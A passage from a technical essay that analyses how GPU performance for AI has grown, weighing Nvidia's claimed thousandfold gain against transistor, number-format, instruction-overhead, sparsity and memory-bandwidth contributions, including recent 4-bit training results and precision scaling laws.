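The thousandfold figure compares a 32-bit operation in 2012 with an 8-bit operation in 2022. Dally's chart labels the whole axis as 8-bit operations, although the K20X had no faster 8-bit mode. The comparison is fair for inference when 8-bit numbers give equally good answers, but the gain is smaller for other work. Multiplying each rate by its number of bits, as in Epoch AI's price-performance data, gives a gain of about 127-fold without sparsity.

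Leaving out sparsity halves the headline figure to about 500. The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations per second only when the weights have the required pattern of zeros, a mode that SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* says "no one uses". A forecaster estimating the gain on real workloads should probably start from the lower figure.

Programs limited by memory bandwidth gained even less. Bandwidth rose 12-fold, and an 8-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one, so the H100 can fetch at most 48 times as many numbers per second as the K20X. A program with this limit on both chips can't have sped up by more than that unless it also reused its data better.

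Software further complicates the comparison. In the MLPerf training results that Dally showed, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first entry, about what their peak rates would suggest. But over the same two and a half years, better software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maximum speedups come from the same test, the new hardware contributed a factor of only 2.7.

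### The 2026 update

In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a talk at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) extended the chart to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The total gain is now about 5,000-fold in 12 years. Number formats contribute a factor of 32, because Blackwell can use 4-bit numbers, while process contributes 3 and sparsity still contributes 2. Putting two dies in one package and counting them as one GPU adds a new factor of 2. Dally gave no number for complex instructions, but dividing 5,000 by the other factors leaves 13, about the same as in 2023.

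Dally acknowledged that including the second die "kind of cheated a little bit". In answer to a question, he said the real figure for a single GPU is 2,500, which is also the right figure for price-performance.

Dally also explains in the talk why the factor for process is small. Dally considers the spacing of the wires on the chip a better guide to progress than the names 28 nm and 4 nm, which suggest a sevenfold improvement but are "a little bit made up". The spacing has shrunk by slightly less than a factor of 3. Shrinking it by a factor of 2.8 in both directions fits 7.8 times as many transistors into the same area, which matches the rise in density from the K20X to the H100. So a factor of about 3 in energy efficiency and one of about 8 in density describe the same progress in manufacturing.

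From the H100 to Blackwell, the peak rate rose about fivefold. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 2. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, Blackwell's B200 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100. Multiplying the two factors gives 5.2, so apart from the gain from shorter numbers, the peak rate grew only in line with the number of transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same pattern within a single kind of chip.

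The gain in actual training was smaller. NVIDIA reports that Blackwell GPUs using 4-bit numbers trained Llama 3.1 405B up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs using 8-bit numbers. That is up to 1.6 times as fast per die, including gains from better software and training methods.

### How far better transistors can speed up a language model

*Defying Moore* starts from the workload instead of the chip. It asks how much faster a program would run if engineers moved the same design to a newer process and filled the same area, about 800 mm², with more circuits. The answer depends on what the program spends its time waiting for:

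**speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)**

The three *r* terms are shares of the running time on the old chip and add up to 1. *r_bw* is the share for operations limited by memory bandwidth, and *r_c* is the share for those limited by arithmetic. *r_l* is the share for operations limited by latency, which are too small or irregular to keep either the memory or the arithmetic circuits busy. Each *s* is the speedup of that kind of operation on the new chip. The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a program that don't speed up eventually take up most of its running time.

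For the move from 12 nm to 3 nm, the study sets the speedups as follows:

- **Bandwidth:** *s_bw* = 1. Designers can attach fast memory to a chip made on an old process as well as to one made on a new process, so the study gives the process no credit for faster memory.
- **Arithmetic:** *s_c* = 14.5. The same area holds 6.7 times as many circuits, which run 2.165 times as fast.
- **Latency:** *s_l* = 2.6. Extra circuits help here only through larger caches and similar aids, so the study raises the 6.7 to a power below one. With a square-root law, the result is about 2.6.

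A typical language model has shares of 0.26 for bandwidth, 0.64 for arithmetic and 0.10 for latency, which gives

**1 ÷ (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039) ≈ 2.9**

On the new chip, the program spends about three quarters of its time waiting for memory. Even infinitely fast arithmetic and zero latency would only raise the speedup to 1 ÷ 0.26, or 3.8. By comparison, three generations of Moore's law would traditionally have given a factor of 8. In the study's calculations, the step from 7 nm to 3 nm alone gives a factor of 1.45.

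*Defying Moore* estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12 nm one, so a die of the same size that runs 2.9 times as fast does only about 1.1 times as much work per dollar of silicon. The gain per dollar is larger for a complete system, because the memory, network and building don't become more expensive when the die does, and a faster die makes better use of them.

Most of the formula's inputs affect the result less than they seem to. The language-model shares of time come from a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100, but the formula needs shares on the old chip. On Nvidia's V100, a real 12 nm chip, the language model BERT spent 25% of its time on bandwidth-limited operations, 72% on arithmetic and 3% on latency. These shares give a speedup of 3.2. Leaving out the faster clock lowers the original result to 2.5.

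The assumption about memory matters much more. Doubling bandwidth along with the change of process raises the speedup from 2.9 to 4.7, and quadrupling it raises the speedup to 6.8. Such increases are realistic, since Nvidia more than tripled bandwidth between the V100 and the H100. Holding bandwidth fixed would therefore be a poor way to predict the speed of the next chip, although it is the right way to isolate what the transistors contribute.

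The study checked its formula against real hardware. The formula predicted that six MLPerf workloads would run 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast on an A100 as on a V100, and they ran 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. The prediction was close for BERT (2.3 predicted, 2.1 measured) and far off for a recommendation model (1.8 predicted, 1.2 measured). The check used the A100's actual increase in bandwidth, so it supports the formula but does not test the assumption that *s_bw* is 1.

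### Galileo, a 12 nm design on paper

The same study simulates a chip called Galileo to find out what design can do without better transistors. Galileo is a grid of identical tiles, each with a simple processor, a row of arithmetic circuits and a share of the on-chip memory. The tiles send data to one another before it is needed, and can send one copy to several tiles at once. Galileo omits the GPU's large register files, thousands of threads and 64-bit arithmetic. One version, the G7, has about the same peak rate as the A100, and a larger one, the G5, is meant to compete with the H100.

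| | G7 (simulated) | A100 | G5 (simulated) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| 16-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Power limit (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Inference speed | 2.5× the A100 | 1 | 1.4× the H100 | 1 |
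| Training speed | 2.2× the A100 | 1 | 1.1× the H100 | 1 |

The speeds are geometric means over the MLPerf workloads. The G7 and the A100 have almost the same peak, so the G7 leads because it keeps its circuits busy more of the time. It does this with smaller batches and less memory traffic. The simulated energy savings are larger than the speed gains, with the G7 doing about six to seven times as much work per unit of energy as the A100, and the G5 three to four times as much as the H100.

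Galileo's lead shrinks quickly against newer transistors. To match the H100's peak, the G5 would have to be larger than the biggest die a chip factory can print, so its peak is only 78% as high. It loses to the H100 on BERT training, where the H100 uses 8-bit numbers, though Galileo's designers could add the same feature. *Defying Moore* acknowledges that matching raw computing power on an old process gets harder as newer chips get more transistors.

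The H100 in the table also has the specifications of the slower, 350-watt version. Its listed speed comes from results that Nvidia published relative to the A100, and it isn't clear that they were measured on the same version. Nvidia says the 350-watt H100 performs 65% as well as the 700-watt version on a set of ten applications. If Galileo's results are relative to the slower version, the faster H100 would beat the G5 at both training and inference, though with twice the power.

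A simulation like this can also miss much of what slows down real chips. The model estimates area and power from published data on similar components, and uses a simple bandwidth formula for external memory. It covers a single chip, so it leaves out the communication between chips that large models depend on. It also gives the G7 only 16 GB of memory, too little for the weights of most current language models. The software doesn't exist as a product either. The study treats its results as a lower bound because programmers could tune the software further, but software has hurt the performance of new accelerators more often than it has helped.

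Comparisons with real chips also suggest that Galileo would be unlikely to keep its full lead if it were built. The G7's 16-bit peak per square millimetre would be 4.2 times that of the V100, which is also made at 12 nm. Its clock is 1.6 times as fast, which explains part of the difference, and the rest has to come from leaving out circuits. Google's TPU v4 leaves out much the same things and has transistors as good as the A100's, yet it trained at most 1.67 times as fast as the A100. The simulated G7 trains 2.2 times as fast as the A100 with much worse transistors. It is plausible that Galileo would save energy, since the TPU v4 also had a clear lead in performance per watt, but the size of the simulated savings is less plausible.

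### Why these accounts disagree with the accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's measure of design gain, CSR, was at most 1.6 for successive GPUs, while Nvidia's design factors multiply to 400. Much of this gap arises because Nvidia's chart measures neural-network arithmetic instead of video games and covers a period that includes the change to a new kind of circuit.

Applying a rough version of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method to that chart brings the two accounts much closer together. The table calculates the physical gain as transistor count times clock speed and ignores power limits.

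| Period | Rise in peak rate | Physical gain | Design gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to P100, before matrix units | 5.4× | 4.4× | 1.2× |
| P100 to H100, with matrix units | 189× | 6.3× | 30× |

Before Nvidia added matrix units, its chips showed little or no gain from design, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff reported for graphics. Nearly all of the design gain came later, from matrix units, 8-bit numbers and sparsity. *Defying Moore* objects that the accelerator-wall study "lacks concrete treatment for deep learning". This is a little unfair because the study covered image classifiers on FPGAs, but those chips could not have shown the later gain either.

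Most of the remaining difference between the accounts comes from how they treat extra transistors. When a designer uses a denser process to add more multipliers, Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit the whole increase to transistors. Nvidia credits transistors only with the energy they save. *Defying Moore* credits them with the added multipliers, but only to the extent that these make the workload run faster. The transistors' contribution from an eightfold increase in density can therefore appear as a factor of 8, 3 or 2, although nobody disputes the facts about the chips.

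A forecast is safest when it uses one method throughout. If its transistor term projects how many transistors a dollar buys, its design term has to come from gains per transistor, such as the factor of 37 to 90 for Nvidia's decade. Combining that transistor term with Nvidia's factor of 400 would count the added circuits twice. If the transistor term projects energy efficiency instead, the forecast also needs a term for rising power, because Nvidia got a threefold gain from using more power, separate from any gain in efficiency.

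Memory makes the comparison even harder. Nvidia's peak rates don't reflect it, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff's physical model has no input for bandwidth. Only *Defying Moore* includes memory explicitly, but it holds memory fixed. Faster memory raises delivered performance on real workloads, and any method that divides out only the processor's transistors will count that improvement as a design gain. Much of the credit belongs to the companies that make memory chips. Their progress has its own costs and limits, so a forecast of delivered performance should project bandwidth separately.

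## Instruction overhead, number formats and sparsity: what is left to gain

Leaving memory aside, designers can get more arithmetic from the same transistors by spending less energy on instructions, using shorter numbers, or skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia credits most of its thousandfold gain to these changes. Matrix instructions already provide nearly all of the gain available from reducing the energy spent on instructions. The length of the numbers can be halved only twice more, and each halving is likely to bring much less than a twofold gain. Skipping zeros could in principle double the speed of existing chips, but programmers seem to make little use of it.

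Energy is a good basis for comparing these methods, because heat limits how fast a large chip can run:

**operations per second = power ÷ energy per operation**

A 700-watt chip that uses 1 picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule) per operation can do at most 700 trillion operations per second. If each operation used half as much energy, the chip could do twice as many per second, provided it had enough circuits.

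### Where a processor's energy goes

In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) examined how much energy a chip with four general-purpose processors uses to compress high-definition video. The chip needed 8.6 billion instructions per frame, at about 140 pJ each, and used 500 times as much energy as a custom chip doing the same job.

The arithmetic circuits accounted for about a twentieth of the 140 pJ. The rest went on fetching and decoding instructions, reading registers and caches, and keeping the steps in order. Removing the instruction fetch alone would have improved efficiency by less than a third, while removing everything except the arithmetic circuits would have improved it 20-fold. The custom chip's remaining advantage, a factor of 25, came from simpler arithmetic and better reuse of data. Video compression mostly needs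 8-bit and 16-bit integer operations, which take a few tenths of a picojoule each, while the processor's general-purpose arithmetic circuits used about 7 pJ per instruction.

Hameed and colleagues then customised the processors step by step. They first added instructions that handle up to 18 numbers at once, much as GPUs do. This cut energy use tenfold, but overhead still accounted for about 90% of the remaining energy. Next they added special circuits for each part of the task, including one that compares 256 pairs of pixels on a single instruction. In that part of the task, useful arithmetic rose to about 40% of the energy, and the processor came within a factor of three of the custom chip. The processor was still programmable, but each instruction now did enough work to justify its energy overhead.

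### How much removing the overhead can gain

Suppose an instruction spends an amount of energy *a* on arithmetic and *h* times as much on overhead. Its total is *a* × (1 + *h*), and a perfect design that removed all of the overhead would still spend *a*. So:

**largest possible gain from removing overhead = 1 + h**

In his 2023 slides, Dally puts the overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 pJ, which covers fetching it, decoding it and fetching its inputs. The table applies the bound to his figures. The CPU figures are for a 28 nm chip and the GPU figures for a 45 nm process.

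| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | h | Largest gain (1 + h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit integer addition on a CPU (ARM A-15) | 0.032 | 7,800 | 7,800× |
| One 16-bit floating-point multiply-add | 1.5 | 20 | 21× |
| Four multiply-adds in one instruction | 6 | 5 | 6× |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 0.27 | 1.27× |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 | 0.19 | 1.19× |

(Dally's slide lists the overhead of the two matrix instructions as 22% and 16%, but these are shares of the total energy rather than ratios to the arithmetic.)

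The 16-bit matrix instruction does about as much arithmetic as 73 separate multiply-adds. Those would take 73 × 31.5 pJ, or about 2,300 pJ, while the matrix instruction takes 140 pJ, which is 16 times less. Removing all overhead would give a 21-fold gain. Matrix instructions already provide a factor of 16, so a custom chip with no instructions at all could gain at most a further factor of 1.27 over a GPU with matrix units.

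The real limit is probably a little higher, but no plausible correction would raise it to a factor of ten. Dally uses the same 30 pJ for every instruction, although a matrix instruction fetches more numbers than a single multiply-add. Google's TPU v4 had 2.2 times the A100's performance per watt on equal transistors. That is more than the limit allows, so part of the lead must have other causes, such as the TPU's larger grids, which reuse each input more often.

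Hameed and colleagues had expected specialised hardware to improve efficiency less for floating-point work. A floating-point operation uses about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in video compression, so they judged that a processor doing ten floating-point operations at once would already be close to the best possible efficiency.

Overhead can rise again, however, because shorter numbers reduce the energy used by the arithmetic but not the energy used by the instruction. If the arithmetic energy in the 16-bit matrix instruction fell from 110 pJ to 28 pJ, *h* would rise from 0.27 to 1.1. Designers can prevent this by making each instruction multiply larger matrices, but that doesn't bring a new gain.

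### Why shorter numbers save so much

In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 64 one-bit products and multiplying two 4-bit integers takes 16. Halving the number of bits therefore shrinks a multiplier to about a quarter of its size, while adders, registers and wires shrink only to about half.

The figures on Dally's slides, all for a 45 nm process, show the difference. The energies come from a 2014 talk by the engineer Mark Horowitz, and the areas from circuit-design software.

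| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |

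Multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a sixteenth of the energy of multiplying 32-bit ones, because the energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Adding them takes about a third of the energy. A similar rule applies to floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent that sets the number's size, and a fraction that holds its digits. To multiply two of them, the chip multiplies the fractions but only adds the exponents, so the energy and chip area needed depend mostly on the length of the fraction. The fraction has 24 bits in FP32 and 11 in FP16, and the square of 24 ÷ 11 is 4.8, close to the 4.7-fold difference in area between the two multipliers.

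Shorter number formats saved little energy until matrix instructions spread the overhead over many operations. With 30 pJ of overhead, an instruction that does a single multiply-add takes 34.6 pJ in FP32 and 31.5 pJ in FP16, a saving of only 9%. For an instruction that does 73 multiply-adds, switching from FP32 to FP16 cuts the energy from about 370 pJ to 140 pJ, a factor of 2.6. The gain from each change depends on the other, so a forecaster can't measure the two gains separately and multiply them.

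The same caution applies to Epoch AI's estimate that 16-bit matrix units are roughly ten times as fast as ordinary FP32 circuits, because that figure combines the gains from shorter numbers and matrix instructions. The average gain over FP32 across the chips Epoch AI studied was about 8-fold for 16-bit numbers, 13-fold for 8-bit and 18-fold for 4-bit, so the last two halvings multiplied speed by only 1.6 and 1.4. Nvidia's H100 gained more, 15-fold at 16 bits and 30-fold at 8 bits. But it was already about 7 times as fast as with FP32 when using TF32, a 19-bit format that its matrix units support. Most of its gain at 16 bits therefore came from the matrix units and the modest shortening from 32 bits to 19.

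If energy falls with the square of the number of bits, the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the limit for conventional transistors at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits and 5 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, a 17-fold difference. Current chips gain much less from shorter numbers. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, the GB200's peak rate with 4-bit numbers is 4 times its 16-bit rate, and the GB300's is 6 times. Multipliers are only part of a chip. The wires and registers that feed them shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, and the matrix units still add up the products in 32 bits.

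### Training in 4 bits

Going from 32-bit numbers to 1-bit numbers takes five halvings, and engineers have already made three of them. Training in 16 bits is routine, 8-bit training is common, and Nvidia now trains its own large models mostly in 4 bits.

A 4-bit floating-point number can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the negatives of these. To cover a useful range, each small block of numbers shares a scale factor. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a more precise 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix has a further scale. Suppose the largest number in a block is 10. NVFP4 can use a scale close to 1.67, so its top value of 6 stands for about 10. MXFP4 rounds the scale up to 2, so its top value stands for 12 and the gaps between values are wider. Storing the scales brings NVFP4 to about 4.5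 bits per number and MXFP4 to 4.25.

Rounding this coarse can ruin training, so Nvidia's recipe has several safeguards. It keeps about 15% of the network, mostly the final layers, in a longer format. It rounds gradients, the corrections to the weights, up or down at random. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, which averages 2.2, whereas ordinary rounding would always lose the 0.2. It also applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads an unusually large number over its neighbours, turning a group of 12, 0, 0 and 0 into 6, 6, 6 and 6. Applying the transform to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the answer unchanged apart from rounding.

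With this recipe, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters (mostly weights) on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss, the prediction error that training reduces, stayed less than 1% above that of an 8-bit run for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Test scores hardly differed, though the 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%.

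Larger models trained in NVFP4 followed in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit training raises the loss, Nvidia copied Ultra at three points during training and continued training each copy for 74 billion tokens in BF16, a 16-bit format. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. This is encouraging but not a full comparison, since no model of that size was trained in 16 bits from the start.

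The safeguards are still necessary. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best available techniques and reduced the loss gap with BF16 to below 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and below 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter one. But when they used 4 bits for every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes also did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can make a 4-bit method look better than it is.

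The layers that stay in 16 bits also limit the speedup. If 15% of the matrix arithmetic stays at its old speed and the rest runs four times as fast, the total speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85/4), or 2.8 times. Converting numbers to 4 bits adds further time. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured the training speed of a model with 8 billion parameters on Blackwell GPUs. The model processed 18,800 tokens per second per GPU in BF16, 27,600 with Nvidia's NVFP4 software and 37,900 with Hu's fastest custom code. A fourfold rise in peak rate therefore made training only 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

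### The price of a slightly higher loss

A model that learns less from each token needs more tokens to reach the same quality, so the gain that matters for a forecast is:

**net gain = speedup ÷ (1 + share of extra tokens)**

*Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (Cim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured both the speedup and the extra tokens needed when training Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed level of quality on AMD's MI355X. Compared with 8-bit training, MXFP4 processed tokens 20% faster but needed 8% to 9% more of them, for a net gain of only 9% to 10%. Without a Hadamard transform, it needed 26% to 27% more tokens, which would have cancelled the whole speedup.

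Better recipes may improve these figures. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the extra training steps that a 20-billion-parameter model needed, relative to BF16, from 20% to 5% by stopping weights from flipping back and forth between two neighbouring 4-bit values. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older chips, so they could not measure a speedup. Their recipe also uses random rounding and randomised Hadamard transforms. Either technique kept Cim and colleagues' model from converging when every matrix multiplication was in 4 bits, so a recipe that works for one model may not work for another.

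Most other studies report only a difference in loss, but Nvidia's NVFP4 paper allows a rough conversion into tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter model, loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and 1.5% higher with NVFP4. Matching NVFP4's loss with MXFP4 took 36% more tokens. At that rate, Nemotron 3 Ultra's 0.4% gap would take about 13% more tokens to close.

Hu's results look much weaker after the same conversion. One recipe ran at 37,200 tokens per second, twice the BF16 speed, but its final loss was 2.11% higher. Making up for that would take about 90% more tokens, which would cancel nearly all of the speedup. A slower recipe that kept the last four blocks of layers in BF16 ran 1.44 times as fast as BF16 with a loss 0.87% higher, for a net speedup of about 1.1 times.

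The conversion may understate the gain from 4-bit training. It comes from a single model, and both Nvidia and Hu found that test scores do not follow loss closely. Nvidia also found that switching to 16 bits near the end of a run removes much of the gap. Still, the evidence so far suggests that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training gains well under the factor of two to three that Nvidia's peak rates imply.

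### Scaling laws for precision

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to such a formula, using 465 training runs with 3 to 16 bits. They found that using fewer bits has the same effect as having fewer parameters. For weights, the rule is:

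**effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))**

*N* is the number of parameters, *P* is the number of bits and *γ* measures how sensitive the model is to losing bits. Using fewer bits for the activations (the intermediate results) and the stored context multiplies the result by two more factors of the same form.

An invented example shows why using fewer bits per number eventually stops helping. Suppose *γ* is 3 bits for all three parts, and the compute an operation takes is proportional to its bits, so a fixed amount of compute supports twice as many parameters at 8 bits as at 16.

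| Bits | Parameters the budget buys | Share that is effective | Effective parameters, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1× | 99% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2× | 81% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4× | 40% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 8× | 12% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 16× | 2% | 0.4 |

In this example, going from 16 bits to 8 gains a factor of 1.6, going from 8 to 4 gains nothing, and going from 4 to 2 does harm. A smaller *γ* would move the best choice towards fewer bits. Because the effective share depends only on the number of bits, the best choice is the same for every budget. Kumar and colleagues concluded that both 16-bit training and the race to go below 4 bits may be suboptimal.

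Their largest models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and training methods have improved since. Using a newer method, *QuEST* (2025) found that 4 bits was slightly better than 3 and consistently better than anything longer. The method also kept training stable with 1-bit weights and activations, though 1 bit was not the best choice.

Later scaling laws are less encouraging for the largest training runs. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the best precision rises with the compute budget, and that at low precision, training data beyond a certain amount makes a model worse. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) also predicts that larger budgets call for more bits. Its squared error in predicting the loss of 4-bit models is up to 11 times lower than that of earlier laws. If these laws hold for larger training runs, forecasters should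 not assume that the frontier models of the 2030s will use fewer bits than today's.

Nemotron 3 Ultra had a smaller loss gap than Nvidia's smaller models, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, it trained on only about 36 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 800 for the 12-billion-parameter model, and these laws predict that short numbers do least harm when the ratio of data to parameters is low.

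Inference can use shorter number formats than training, because a company can train a model in a longer format and shorten the weights afterwards. But Kumar and colleagues found that shortening the weights does more damage when the model was trained on more data, and that each bit removed multiplies the damage by a constant factor. They suggest that a heavily trained model stores more information in its weights, so rounding them destroys more. Llama 3 8B trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. Companies train small models this heavily to make inference cheaper, but the heavy training leaves less to gain from shortening their weights.

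### The two halvings that remain

Only two halvings of number width remain, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1, and they would save less energy than the earlier ones. By Horowitz's figures, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 pJ and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes 0.1 pJ. The table assumes that each halving cuts the energy of the multiplication to a quarter and leaves that of the addition unchanged.

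| Step | Multiplication plus addition (pJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 4.6 → 0.30 | 15× |
| 8 bits to 4 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 2× |
| 4 bits to 2 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 1.3× |
| 2 bits to 1 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 1.1× |

With 4-bit numbers, the adder uses more energy than the multiplier. Sums of small products need fewer digits, so designers could use narrower adders, and the real gains might be somewhat larger. Layers that stay in a longer format would reduce the gains. If 15% of the arithmetic remained in 16 bits and the rest went from four times its 16-bit speed to eight times, the total speedup would rise from 2.8 times to 3.9 times, a further gain of a factor of 1.4.

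Some models use only one or two bits per weight. In a ternary model, each weight is −1, 0 or 1 (1.58 bits), so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) found that a small model trained with ternary weights from the start performed better than much larger models that were reduced to about one bit per weight after training. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites newer examples, including Maple, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters.

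Very short number formats reduce model quality. In *pQuant* (2026), 1-bit and ternary models had a higher loss than a 16-bit model of the same size, and the gap persisted as the models grew to 1.3 billion parameters. pQuant nearly closed the gap by adding 8-bit branches, so its result depends on keeping some longer numbers.

Ternary weights also do little to speed up training computation. Kumar and colleagues point out that current GPUs need both inputs to a matrix multiplication to be in the same format. If only the weights are in a shorter format, the chip converts them to the longer format and multiplies at that format's speed.

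The main saving is in memory during inference, and developers may use it to run a bigger model. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) compares models that fit in a similar amount of memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model does nearly eight times as many multiply-accumulates per token as the 16-bit one, though it could still be the best use of a memory-bound chip.

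Better formats with the same number of bits may help a little. Dally proposes storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. In his comparison of 4-bit formats, the largest rounding error is 33% for integers, 13% for floating point and 9% for logarithms. Logarithms therefore make 4-bit numbers more accurate, but they do not halve the number of bits again.

Dally also describes a small 5 nm research chip that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, more than ten times the H100's efficiency at 8 bits. It reached this figure at its lowest voltage, with half of its input values equal to zero. Chips run slowly at low voltage, and this one's clock ranges from 152 MHz to 1,760 MHz. A buyer would need many more of them for the same speed, so the gain in operations per dollar would be far smaller than the gain in operations per joule.

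### Skipping zeros

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip that skips zeros can finish sooner. Trained networks have many weights close to zero, and engineers can often set these to exactly zero and retrain the rest to compensate. This is called pruning. But the zeros fall in irregular places, so the chip has to store the position of every remaining weight and find the matching input, and some circuits run out of work before others.

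Nvidia's 2:4 scheme, introduced with the A100, avoids this by requiring at least two zeros in every four weights. The chip stores the other two weights with their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs. If the weights are 0, 3, 0 and −1 and the inputs are 5, 2, 7 and 4, it calculates 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2 with two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same time, so all the circuits stay busy and the peak rate doubles.

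The scheme saves a smaller share of memory as numbers get shorter, because each position still takes two bits. Four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36, a saving of 44%. Four 4-bit weights shrink from 16 bits to 12, a saving of 25%.

The advertised factor of two also requires every matrix multiplication to use the pattern. If a share *u* of the arithmetic does, the speedup is:

**1 ÷ (1 − u/2)**

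At 10% use, the gain is 1.05, and at 50% it is 1.33. Good measurements of *u* are hard to find, but it appears to be low. SemiAnalysis says no one uses the mode, Nvidia's recommendations for 4-bit training do not include it, and Epoch AI leaves sparsity out of its performance figures. For a forecast of training compute, a factor of 1 is therefore a better starting point than 2. Wider use could still bring part of the missing gain without new hardware.

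Future chips could skip more calculations. Dally suggests using patterns with fewer nonzero weights and also skipping activations that are zero. Keeping one weight in eight would give at most an eightfold gain, and only if the model worked as well without the other seven. Pruning and short number formats both rely on redundant information in the network, so a model already reduced to 4 bits may tolerate less pruning.

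The most widely used form of sparsity, the mixture-of-experts model, needs no special circuits. Its layers are divided into many parts, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token, which avoids nine tenths of the arithmetic that a conventional model of its size would need. Ordinary matrix units handle this well because the skipped parts are large, regular blocks. Forecasts usually count this saving as progress in algorithms, so a forecaster who also includes it in a hardware term for sparsity would count it twice.

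## Memory limits and chips built for a single model

The speed at which a language model writes an answer is mostly limited by memory, as were most of the first TPU's applications in 2015, so faster arithmetic alone helps little. Designers have responded by moving the weights closer to the arithmetic circuits, and the start-up Taalas has built one model's weights into the chip itself. For a single user, its chip generates text about 29 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. Its lead in total output is much smaller, because a GPU can serve many users at once. A chip with fixed weights also can't train a model.

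### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years. At those rates, arithmetic speed would grow 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth about 5-fold.

Newer data show a wider gap between arithmetic speed and memory. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, tracked Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit every 1.67 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, 16-bit speed grows about 130-fold in ten years and bandwidth about 8-fold. Their figures differ from Epoch AI's partly because they count matrix units together with ordinary arithmetic circuits.

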